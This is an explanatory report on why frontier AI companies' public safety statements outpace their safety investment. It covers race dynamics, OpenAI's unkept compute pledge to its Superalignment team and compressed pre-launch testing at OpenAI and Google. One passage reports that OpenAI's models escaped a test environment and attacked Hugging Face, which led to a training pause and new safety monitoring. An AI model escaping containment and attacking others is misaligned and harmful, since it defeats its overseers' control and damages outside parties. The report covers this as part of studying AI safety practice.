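# Competition and the gap between what AI companies say about safety and what they invest in it

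## What the gap is and why competition might cause it

Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They tell governments that safety is vital, but several have promised computing power, testing or pauses that they later withheld, shortened or withdrew. One explanation is that they are insincere. Another is that they are in a race, where the rewards for being first are large enough to tempt each company to trade safety for speed. A company in a race can mean what it says about safety and still do less safety work than it would like.

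The gap is the difference between the safety effort a company states in public or to governments and the effort it makes internally. Safety investment is the compute, staff, money and time that a company spends on finding and reducing the dangers of its models. Compute, the processing capacity used to train, test and run models, matters most for the argument because everyone inside the company wants it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that starts with half its compute in capability research, 45 per cent serving customers and 5 per cent in safety research. The numbers are illustrative, but a chip that runs safety experiments neither earns money nor trains the next model.

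### Four forms of the gap

The plainest form of the gap is a promise that a company does not keep. The obvious candidate is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to work on controlling superintelligent AI. Proving a case like this usually takes inside information, because outsiders don't know how much compute the company's safety researchers got.

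A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. Suppose it has published a pause promise, a commitment to stop training or withhold a model at a stated danger threshold if safeguards are inadequate. If it moves the threshold as its models get close, it has not broken the promise. Anyone can compare the old text with the new, but the company's reasons are harder to judge, because a threshold set several years earlier may have been a bad guess.

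A company's safety spending can be called low even if it never promised to spend more, but only by comparison with some standard. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) wrote that investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of that column, Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. As a standard, Gan cites a 2024 proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others that at least a third of AI research and development budgets go to safety and ethical use. Olson's figure is a share of all employees and leaves out compute, while the proposal concerns research budgets, so comparing the two doesn't show that the companies spend a tenth of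 what they should.

Finally, a company can call for strict rules in public and lobby against them in private. This form of the gap is independent of the other three, because even a company with a large, well-funded safety team can do it.

### Three yardsticks for "underinvestment"

A company can underinvest in safety relative to its own promise, its stated view of the risk, or what would be best for society. It can meet one of these standards and fall short of another, as some invented numbers show.

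Take a company worth $1 trillion to its owners. It promised to spend $1 billion on safety and did so, which settles the matter of the promise. Its chief executive says there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would wipe the company out. If another $10 billion of safety work would lower that chance to 8 per cent, the owners would save an expected $20 billion, and a company that declines to spend the money is underinvesting by its own account of the danger. Now suppose the same $10 billion would lower the chance only to 9.5 per cent. The owners save $5 billion, so from their side the work isn't worth doing. But if the catastrophe would also cost everyone else $20 trillion, society forgoes $100 billion of expected benefit. The company has kept its promise and acted sensibly on its stated beliefs, and it still spends far too little. (The reverse can happen too. A company that made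 an extravagant promise could break it and still spend more than society needs.)

The stated-risk yardstick is easier to meet for companies that play down the danger. Anthropic has set itself a high standard. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's October 2026 prospectus for its share sale warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Anthropic also cannot rely on the owners-only sum above, because it is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. The stated-risk yardstick therefore comes close to the social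 one for Anthropic, while a rival whose leaders call catastrophe far-fetched could meet the stated-risk yardstick by spending much less.

### Why a company might spend too little

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, set out much of the economic argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They begin with ordinary product safety. If customers know how safe each product is and care about it, they pay less for the dangerous ones, so companies invest in safety to protect their sales. Lawsuits, regulators and reputation also give companies reason to invest in safety. Askell and colleagues argued that all of these pressures look weaker in AI than in most industries.

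One reason is the externality, a cost of a company's choice that falls on people outside the company. For example, the possible brake fault that led to a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives an example from AI. When a system helps someone make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. The report adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

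Very large harms make the problem worse, because a company can lose no more than it owns. For its owners, a disaster that costs a hundred times the company's value is about as bad as one that just bankrupts it. Insurance may not cover the difference. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the prospectus says little about the risks to everyone else. That is slightly unfair, since a prospectus is written for investors, but it does illustrate an externality, because harm to other people appears mostly where it could lead to fines, lawsuits or lost customers.

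Delaying a release can also lose a company the benefits of an early lead. Askell and colleagues say these can include a better product for longer, customers who find it hard to switch, and first claim on scarce hardware, data and researchers. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. The sums involved have grown since 2019. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years. The leading companies will have to earn a profit on that spending while keeping customers from moving to cheaper models with downloadable weights. Anthropic tells investors that its success depends on having the best models. It also tells them, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), that capabilities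 may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

This step is open to doubt. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. When customers can switch easily, any lead is short-lived, but a company that falls behind loses customers at once, so the pressure to compete may never let up.

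The last step is that safety work is largely a hidden action, meaning that people outside the company cannot observe it. Airline passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and Askell and colleagues think buyers of AI systems are in a similar position. Bengio and colleagues write that developers know what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for legitimate commercial or security reasons. Customers cannot choose to pay extra for care if they cannot tell careful companies from careless ones.

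### Two companies, with numbers

A small example, again with invented figures, illustrates these steps. Companies A and B share a market worth 100. Each can keep up its safety work, which costs 10, or cut it and release sooner. If both move at the same speed, each takes half the market. If only one cuts, it takes 70 and its rival gets 30. Each company that cuts also adds an expected accident loss of 60, of which 12 falls on itself, 12 on its rival and 36 on outsiders. The rival bears part of the loss because a disaster at one company can lead to distrust and new regulation of them all. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic lists an incident at any other frontier company among its own risks.

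| | B keeps safety | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps safety | A gets 40, B gets 40; outsiders lose 0 | A gets 8, B gets 58; outsiders lose 36 |
| A cuts safety | A gets 58, B gets 8; outsiders lose 36 | A gets 26, B gets 26; outsiders lose 72 |

If B keeps its safety work, A gets 58 by cutting its own and 40 by keeping it. If B cuts, A gets 26 by cutting and 8 by keeping. Either way, A gains 18 by cutting, which is 20 in market share plus 10 in saved costs, minus 12 in accident losses. B faces the same choice, so both cut and each gets 26, although each would get 40 if both kept their safety work. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone doesn't solve it, because a company does better by cutting even when it is certain its rival won't.

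If courts make a company that cuts safety pay for the 36 that outsiders lose, its own accident loss rises from 12 to 48, and it loses 18 by cutting instead of gaining 18. When its rival is careful, a company gets 40 if it keeps its safety work and 22 if it cuts. When its rival is careless, it gets 8 if it stays careful and loses 10 if it doesn't. Both companies therefore keep their safety work. Partial liability can be enough, because cutting is unprofitable once a company's own loss exceeds 30, which here means making it pay for more than half of the outsiders' loss.

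Askell and colleagues use the same idea to explain why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not generally race to the bottom on safety: regulation, liability and market pressure already penalize them for failures. Some people expect this to work for AI, and Mills lists President Trump among those who point to civil or criminal liability as the check on careless companies. They would be right in the example, but in practice a victim has to trace the harm to somebody's decision. Bengio and colleagues find it uncertain whether existing law can handle this when responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

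A bigger shared danger can lead competing firms to hold back even without a court to enforce restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-seeking firms that a single disaster would put out of business. It compares two strategies, racing and holding back, and finds that only holding back remains stable once the risk is high enough.

Trust comes back in when the penalty falls only on the company that is less careful than its rival. Suppose a company that cuts alone pays a fine of 25, so that it gets 33 instead of 58, while two companies that both cut pay nothing. Keeping safety is now the better choice if the other company keeps it, and the worse choice if the other cuts. With *p* as A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful, A should be careful when

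40*p* + 8(1 − *p*) > 33*p* + 26(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 0.72. A company in this position will say that it is willing to slow down if the others do and unwilling to do so alone. That is how Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stance in the prospectus.

Customers could also change the outcome. If they stopped rewarding the earlier release, the 20 in market share would vanish and a company that cut safety would lose 2, because its own accident loss of 12 exceeds the 10 that safety costs. This variant removes the race but keeps the externality. If the company's own accident loss were 8, it would cut safety even without a race, so low safety spending does not by itself show that competition is to blame. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the contest from the externality in a much fuller model. Averaged over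 the order in which Gan removes them, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the extra catastrophe risk from racing in the baseline case, and for 44 per cent when the assumed danger is lower.

Competition can even raise safety investment if safety is profitable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models businesses that buy access to one AI model, build products on it and bear the cost of its errors, such as bad legal advice to a customer. A firm with better safety training has lower costs and wins business from its rivals, and firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profits. The company that supplies the model may still invest too little, because it doesn't collect the full value of its safety work. Tsoy covers everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophes, so the result has little bearing on the dangers that frontier companies stress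 to governments.

### How much of this is evidence?

The case that competition causes the gap rests mostly on theory. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that economic reasoning and studies of other industries suggested that highly competitive markets underinvest in safety, but that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. Bengio and colleagues remain careful in the 2026 edition, writing that market dynamics "may" pull company incentives away from what is best for society, and that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may" fall behind those that put speed first. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on whether these work in the long run. This matters for the gap because if nobody knows how much a safety measure achieves, a company can drop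 it and plausibly say that little was lost.

### Why praise safety to governments?

The payoff table suggests an answer that doesn't depend on whether a company is sincere. If A is careful, it gets 40 when B is also careful and 8 when B is not. If A has cut its safety work, it gets 58 when B is careful and 26 when B is not. A gains 32 from a careful rival in both cases, so it has the same reason to tell everyone that safety is vital whatever it does itself. Because outsiders cannot check what A does, it loses very little by saying so, and a government learns little from hearing it. Economists call such statements cheap talk, as opposed to costly signals.

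Two companies that are both cutting safety would each do better under a law that bound them both, going from 26 to 40, so either could sincerely ask for the law while continuing to cut until it arrives. Askell and colleagues recall that Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition, arguing that companies would otherwise have too little reason to build in safeguards. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, which expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

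Less flattering motives also lead companies to speak in favor of safety. Askell and colleagues point out that industries sometimes regulate themselves to head off government rules. A company that officials regard as responsible can more easily argue that its own policies are enough. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits. In a role-play game about AI development, players running companies praised safety to governments and cut it internally, though no real money was at stake. A government that hears a company call for caution therefore can't tell from the words alone whether the company wants a rule for everyone, a rule that hurts its rivals, or no rule at all.

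## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute for safety research

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new research team, Superalignment, and promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured to date. The team was to find out how to make superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the work and try to finish it within four years. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and admitted that they had no way of controlling it.

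OpenAI's existing alignment methods relied on people judging a model's behavior, which stops working once the model is much smarter than its judges. The team wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike's comment on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

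OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "To date" limits the promise to what the company had in July 2023, although "secured" could include capacity it had contracted for but not yet received. It is less clear who would receive the compute. Near the top of the page, OpenAI introduces the new team and pledges the compute "to this effort". Further down, it pledges the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and expects many other teams to contribute. It also describes the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. OpenAI could therefore give some of the compute to other teams working on superintelligence alignment without breaking its promise, but ordinary product safety doesn't seem to count.

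### What the team asked for and got

Less than a year later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised compute. Half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work told Kahn that Superalignment had to draw on the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter, and that its allocation never came close to 20 per cent. Researchers who needed more chips between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leadership routinely refused Superalignment's repeated requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and the sources said that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

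In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. According to one source, the team also had more ambitious ideas that it couldn't pursue without more compute.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled and Altman soon returned. Five sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after this. Sutskever never came back to work, which left the team without the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

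Sutskever formally left in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had been "sailing against the wind", sometimes "struggling for compute". Less than eleven months into the four-year project, OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

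Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep pace with "the stakes of each new model". They wanted to focus more on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theories of how to make much more powerful ones safe. If they already held that view in 2023, it may explain some of the refusals.

### The New Yorker's estimate

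Kahn's sources gave no figure for how much compute the team received. In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, reported that the team got about 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary.

Mowshowitz quotes the passage at length in *OpenAI #16*, including the sources of its claims. The range of 1 to 2 per cent came from four people who worked on the team or closely with it. A researcher on the team said most of its compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

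So the figure comes from what people remember and were willing to tell reporters. The investigation as a whole drew on many more sources. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow and Marantz say they spoke to more than a hundred people, and to Altman more than a dozen times. They also obtained memos that Sutskever had compiled and over 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei. But Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 to found Anthropic, so he could not have recorded how the company treated a promise it made in 2023. Some of their four sources may also have been among Kahn's half-dozen, so the two reports don't necessarily confirm each other, though both are consistent with what Leike said publicly when he resigned.

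Kahn's sources also talked despite fearing for their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested equity from former employees who criticized it. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. The sources had little to gain by inventing a grievance anonymously, though former members of a disbanded team may well have one.

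### How much was 20 per cent?

One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the promised amount. The promise could have meant 20 per cent a year for four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years with most of the total in the fourth.

A hypothetical example shows roughly how much was at stake. Suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that its total compute then tripled every year. The promise could mean a single allotment of 20 units, spread evenly over four years. It could also mean that OpenAI would set aside a fifth of its July 2023 chips for safety researchers to use for all four years. Someone who remembered only the "20 per cent" might expect a fifth of whatever OpenAI had each year.

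| Year | Total compute | 20 units, spread evenly | A fifth of the 2023 chips, every year | A fifth of each year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 300 | 5 (1.7%) | 20 (6.7%) | 60 (20%) |
| 3 | 900 | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (2.2%) | 180 (20%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 540 (20%) |
| All four | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) | 80 (2%) | 800 (20%) |

A fifth of every year's compute comes to 800 units, which is 40 times the single allotment and 10 times what the reserved chips would provide. Delay also makes the single allotment a smaller share of a year's compute. If OpenAI gave safety researchers nothing for three years, it could provide all 20 units in the fourth year and use only 0.7 per cent of that year's compute. The four years run until July 2027, so on this reading OpenAI still has time to keep its promise.

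By the New Yorker's figure, the Superalignment team, at least, received neither the reserved chips nor a fifth of every year's compute. The team existed only during the first year, when 1 to 2 per cent would be 1 or 2 of the example's 100 units. That is also below the 5 units due under an even spread, though less clearly, because 1 to 2 per cent of a larger total might have come fairly close to 5 units if OpenAI's compute was growing quickly within that year.

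OpenAI had a reasonable argument for holding most of the compute back, because the team's plan called for the heaviest use at the end, once it had an automated researcher to run. But if OpenAI had been following that plan, it would presumably have told the team when to expect the compute and kept the team in place.

### OpenAI's answer to the Senate

On 22 July 2024 five US senators, led by Brian Schatz, asked Altman whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They asked for the actual percentage if it would not. Their question made the promise sound larger by leaving out that it covered only compute secured by July 2023. It also referred to AI safety in general instead of superintelligence alignment, so the promise they described was easier to keep.

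NDTV reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would uphold the promise. Kwon described the promise as committing at least 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured to AI safety over several years, and said OpenAI had always meant it for safety work across the company rather than for one team. Altman wrote on X that the commitment was for "safety efforts across the entire company", but did not mention the July 2023 limit.

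OpenAI had a point that the promise wasn't only to the Superalignment team, since it said in the 2023 announcement that it expected other teams to contribute. Its argument that the promise covered safety work in general was weaker, because that would let it count tests and filters for ChatGPT that it would have paid for anyway. Kwon also didn't say how much compute had been used so far. If other teams had received the compute that Superalignment was refused, giving that figure would have been the obvious way to show it.

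According to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI defended the reorganization by saying that it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its broader research arm instead of keeping them isolated. This could work well, because researchers who work alongside the people training a model can find problems early and may be able to change the training itself. Holmes still thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. The new structure also makes the 20 per cent pledge harder to check, because the compute for safety research becomes part of a much larger budget.

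By 2026, less than three years after OpenAI published its warning about human extinction, its leaders were talking about safety very differently. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match" much of traditional AI safety, but that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When Farrow and Marantz asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, Tech Brew reports, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing."

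### Was competition to blame?

Competition is a natural explanation. With a quarterly budget, managers must repeatedly weigh safety research against products and the next model. Leike's complaint about "shiny products" fits this explanation, as does the researchers' belief about the better hardware. On the New Yorker Radio Hour, Farrow called it "a very fair argument" that the companies are in "something of a race to the bottom" on safety.

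None of this ties a particular refusal to a competitor's actions. Most of Kahn's sources linked the worsening shortage to the internal fight over Altman's firing. A company with no rivals would also run short of chips, and its managers might also prefer products they could sell soon to research on AI systems that don't exist yet. The best evidence would be OpenAI's records of which projects got the chips that Superalignment was refused, and why, but OpenAI has not published them.

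Murati's remark points to a different problem. If the commitment had never been realistic, OpenAI's leaders did not need pressure from a rival to abandon it, because they had promised something without working out whether they could deliver it. (She could also have meant that it was unrealistic for a company in a race, in which case competition comes back in.)

Competition may do more to explain why OpenAI made the promise. Leike told the New Yorker that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". Researchers who worry about catastrophe can leave for another company, as Amodei and several colleagues had done in 2020, and the offer of a fifth of the compute gave them a reason to stay. OpenAI got that benefit as soon as it announced the promise, but the compute was to be provided later, one budget at a time. Because there was no schedule, no one could call it a breach when OpenAI refused a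 request for compute.

The case is therefore good evidence that OpenAI gave its own team less compute than the team could reasonably expect, but weaker evidence of why. Competition probably made the chips harder to spare. But a promise that specified a yearly amount and named a recipient would have been much harder to ignore under the same pressure.

### The safety teams after Superalignment

The departures continued after May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, and that about 16 were left by August. He attributed the drop to people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

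In September 2024 OpenAI created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company later disbanded that team too, moved its seven members elsewhere and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist.

OpenAI made a bigger change in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, cites a Wired report that OpenAI had put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead.

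The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied the report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, explains that the two accounts agree on most of the facts. Senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI says that they all report to Jain and that the team still exists, while Constantin objects that no single team has an overview of all the risks any more. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the same people may be doing the same work under another manager, which is a reason not to treat every reorganization as a cut.

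The change came weeks after OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model's escape. OpenAI also said that its new safety monitoring needs about 20 per cent extra compute, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The similarity to the share promised in 2023 is a coincidence. Monitoring would count as a safety effort in Altman's broad sense, but it is not research on how to align superintelligence.

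OpenAI accepted a delay while Anthropic saw no need to pause, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition always overrides safety. But an accident changes the incentives, because OpenAI now has to worry about how much another one would hurt it. In September, Altman said that the shift towards safety would have a cost but was worth it to maintain confidence in how US companies develop AI, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He argued in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that the pace of OpenAI's work must depend on safety and not on business pressure.

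## Launch dates and safety testing: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Altman's rule that safety should set the pace is hardest to follow in the last weeks before a launch. By then the company has paid for the training, a rival may have announced its own launch, and testing is the main job left.

Testers check whether the model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Red-teamers act as attackers and look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the model's safeguards. Some companies also use outside testers. OpenAI says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it has worked with the US and British governments' AI institutes and with two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo. Engineers then fix what the testers found, the testers check the fixes, and managers decide whether to launch.

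Much of the safety testing has to wait for the finished model, because an earlier version may lack abilities that the final one has. If training runs three weeks late and the launch date doesn't move, the testers lose three weeks. Delaying the launch is embarrassing and possibly expensive, while customers can't see that the testing was cut short.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them, and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Each company also promised to publish a safety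 framework explaining how it tests models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

The companies also promised to report publicly what their models can and cannot do, and to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but were still supposed to share them with trusted parties such as their home governments. Companies publish most of this information in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests and risks released with the model or near that time. Google calls it a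 model card.

These voluntary commitments set no minimum time for testing, don't require a report on launch day and don't define "deploying". A company can therefore test for a week and publish its report a month after launch without clearly breaking them. Outside testing had also started slowly. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of four leading developers had not yet given the British institute the pre-release access they had agreed to at the previous summit.

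### GPT-4o and the one-week test

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, eight days before the Seoul announcement, so the promise in effect was its 2023 pledge to the White House to test new models. The launch was also the company's first major opportunity to use its new Preparedness Framework, which covers catastrophic risks.

That summer the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Three people familiar with the matter described pressure on the safety team. One said the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

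OpenAI did not dispute that its preparedness team had one week for the tests. A representative of the team said that this was enough time to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team had told itself afterwards, "Let's not do it again." Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

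OpenAI had prepared for a short test. According to the representative, the team held rehearsals in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April the team agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible way to keep the deadline from forcing a bad decision, provided that a week of testing was long enough to reveal a problem. Many of the employees who were dismayed by the process had expected the model to pass.

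The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint* they allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman learned Google would unveil a new Gemini model on 14 May and moved the launch up to 13 May to get ahead of it. They also allege that he personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a separate case, repeats the allegation about Altman.

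The complaints don't independently confirm the Post's account. The Raines cite "reports" for the single week, and both complaints repeat the after-party remark. The alleged change of date matters more, because giving up months of testing to launch a day before Google would directly link a cut in safety work to competition, but the Raines cite no source for the change. OpenAI denied liability in November 2025, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to a news report reposted by 1001rss as *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

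According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), Murati testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's deployment safety board. Her testimony bears on whether OpenAI followed its own review process, but not on how long it tested GPT-4o. The jury sided with OpenAI in the case, which was about whether its leaders had betrayed its charitable mission.

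### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that very short tests had become common at OpenAI. Eight people, either staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that once took several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of a ZDNET article. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months to examine GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who called the change to shorter tests "reckless".

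OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing faster. When Obsolete, a newsletter, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. The explanation is plausible. Six months is a generous baseline, because the first people to test a new kind of model have to invent many of the tests that later teams can reuse. But OpenAI was explaining why shorter testing might be enough less than a year after Held had promised more time for it.

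### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It said the model beat rival systems on common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental". By then, Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME.

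Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the model's release, with only a brief section on safety. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager" and a sign of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April, when the public had been using the model for 34 days, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations, which showed "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking.

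Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind on 29 August of breaking the Seoul commitments. Their letter to its chief executive, organized by the campaign group PauseAI UK (*Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2025), called on Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). It also told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release.

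Giving the institute late access was not clearly a breach, since companies agreed in the Seoul text to outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google's silence is harder to defend, because it had promised to explain how governments take part in its risk assessments but didn't tell journalists until August whether the British institute had seen the model. The "experimental" label is also a weak excuse because anyone could use the model for free, even though there is no agreed definition of deployment. Still, this is a case of late disclosure. If Google tested the model as it says it did, the missing model card doesn't show that the tests were poor.

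Neither the letter nor the press coverage links the launch date to a particular rival release. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that companies were under more pressure than before to be faster, first and dominant. Other companies were also disclosing less. OpenAI released Deep Research in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days late. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". (The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so OpenAI had an argument for not publishing one.) Competition could explain why several companies fell short on disclosure within a few months. But Nolan and Kahn also point to the new Trump administration, which had signalled that it would regulate AI lightly. A company with less to fear from regulators might publish less even if no rival were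 close.

### Grok 4 and the missing system card

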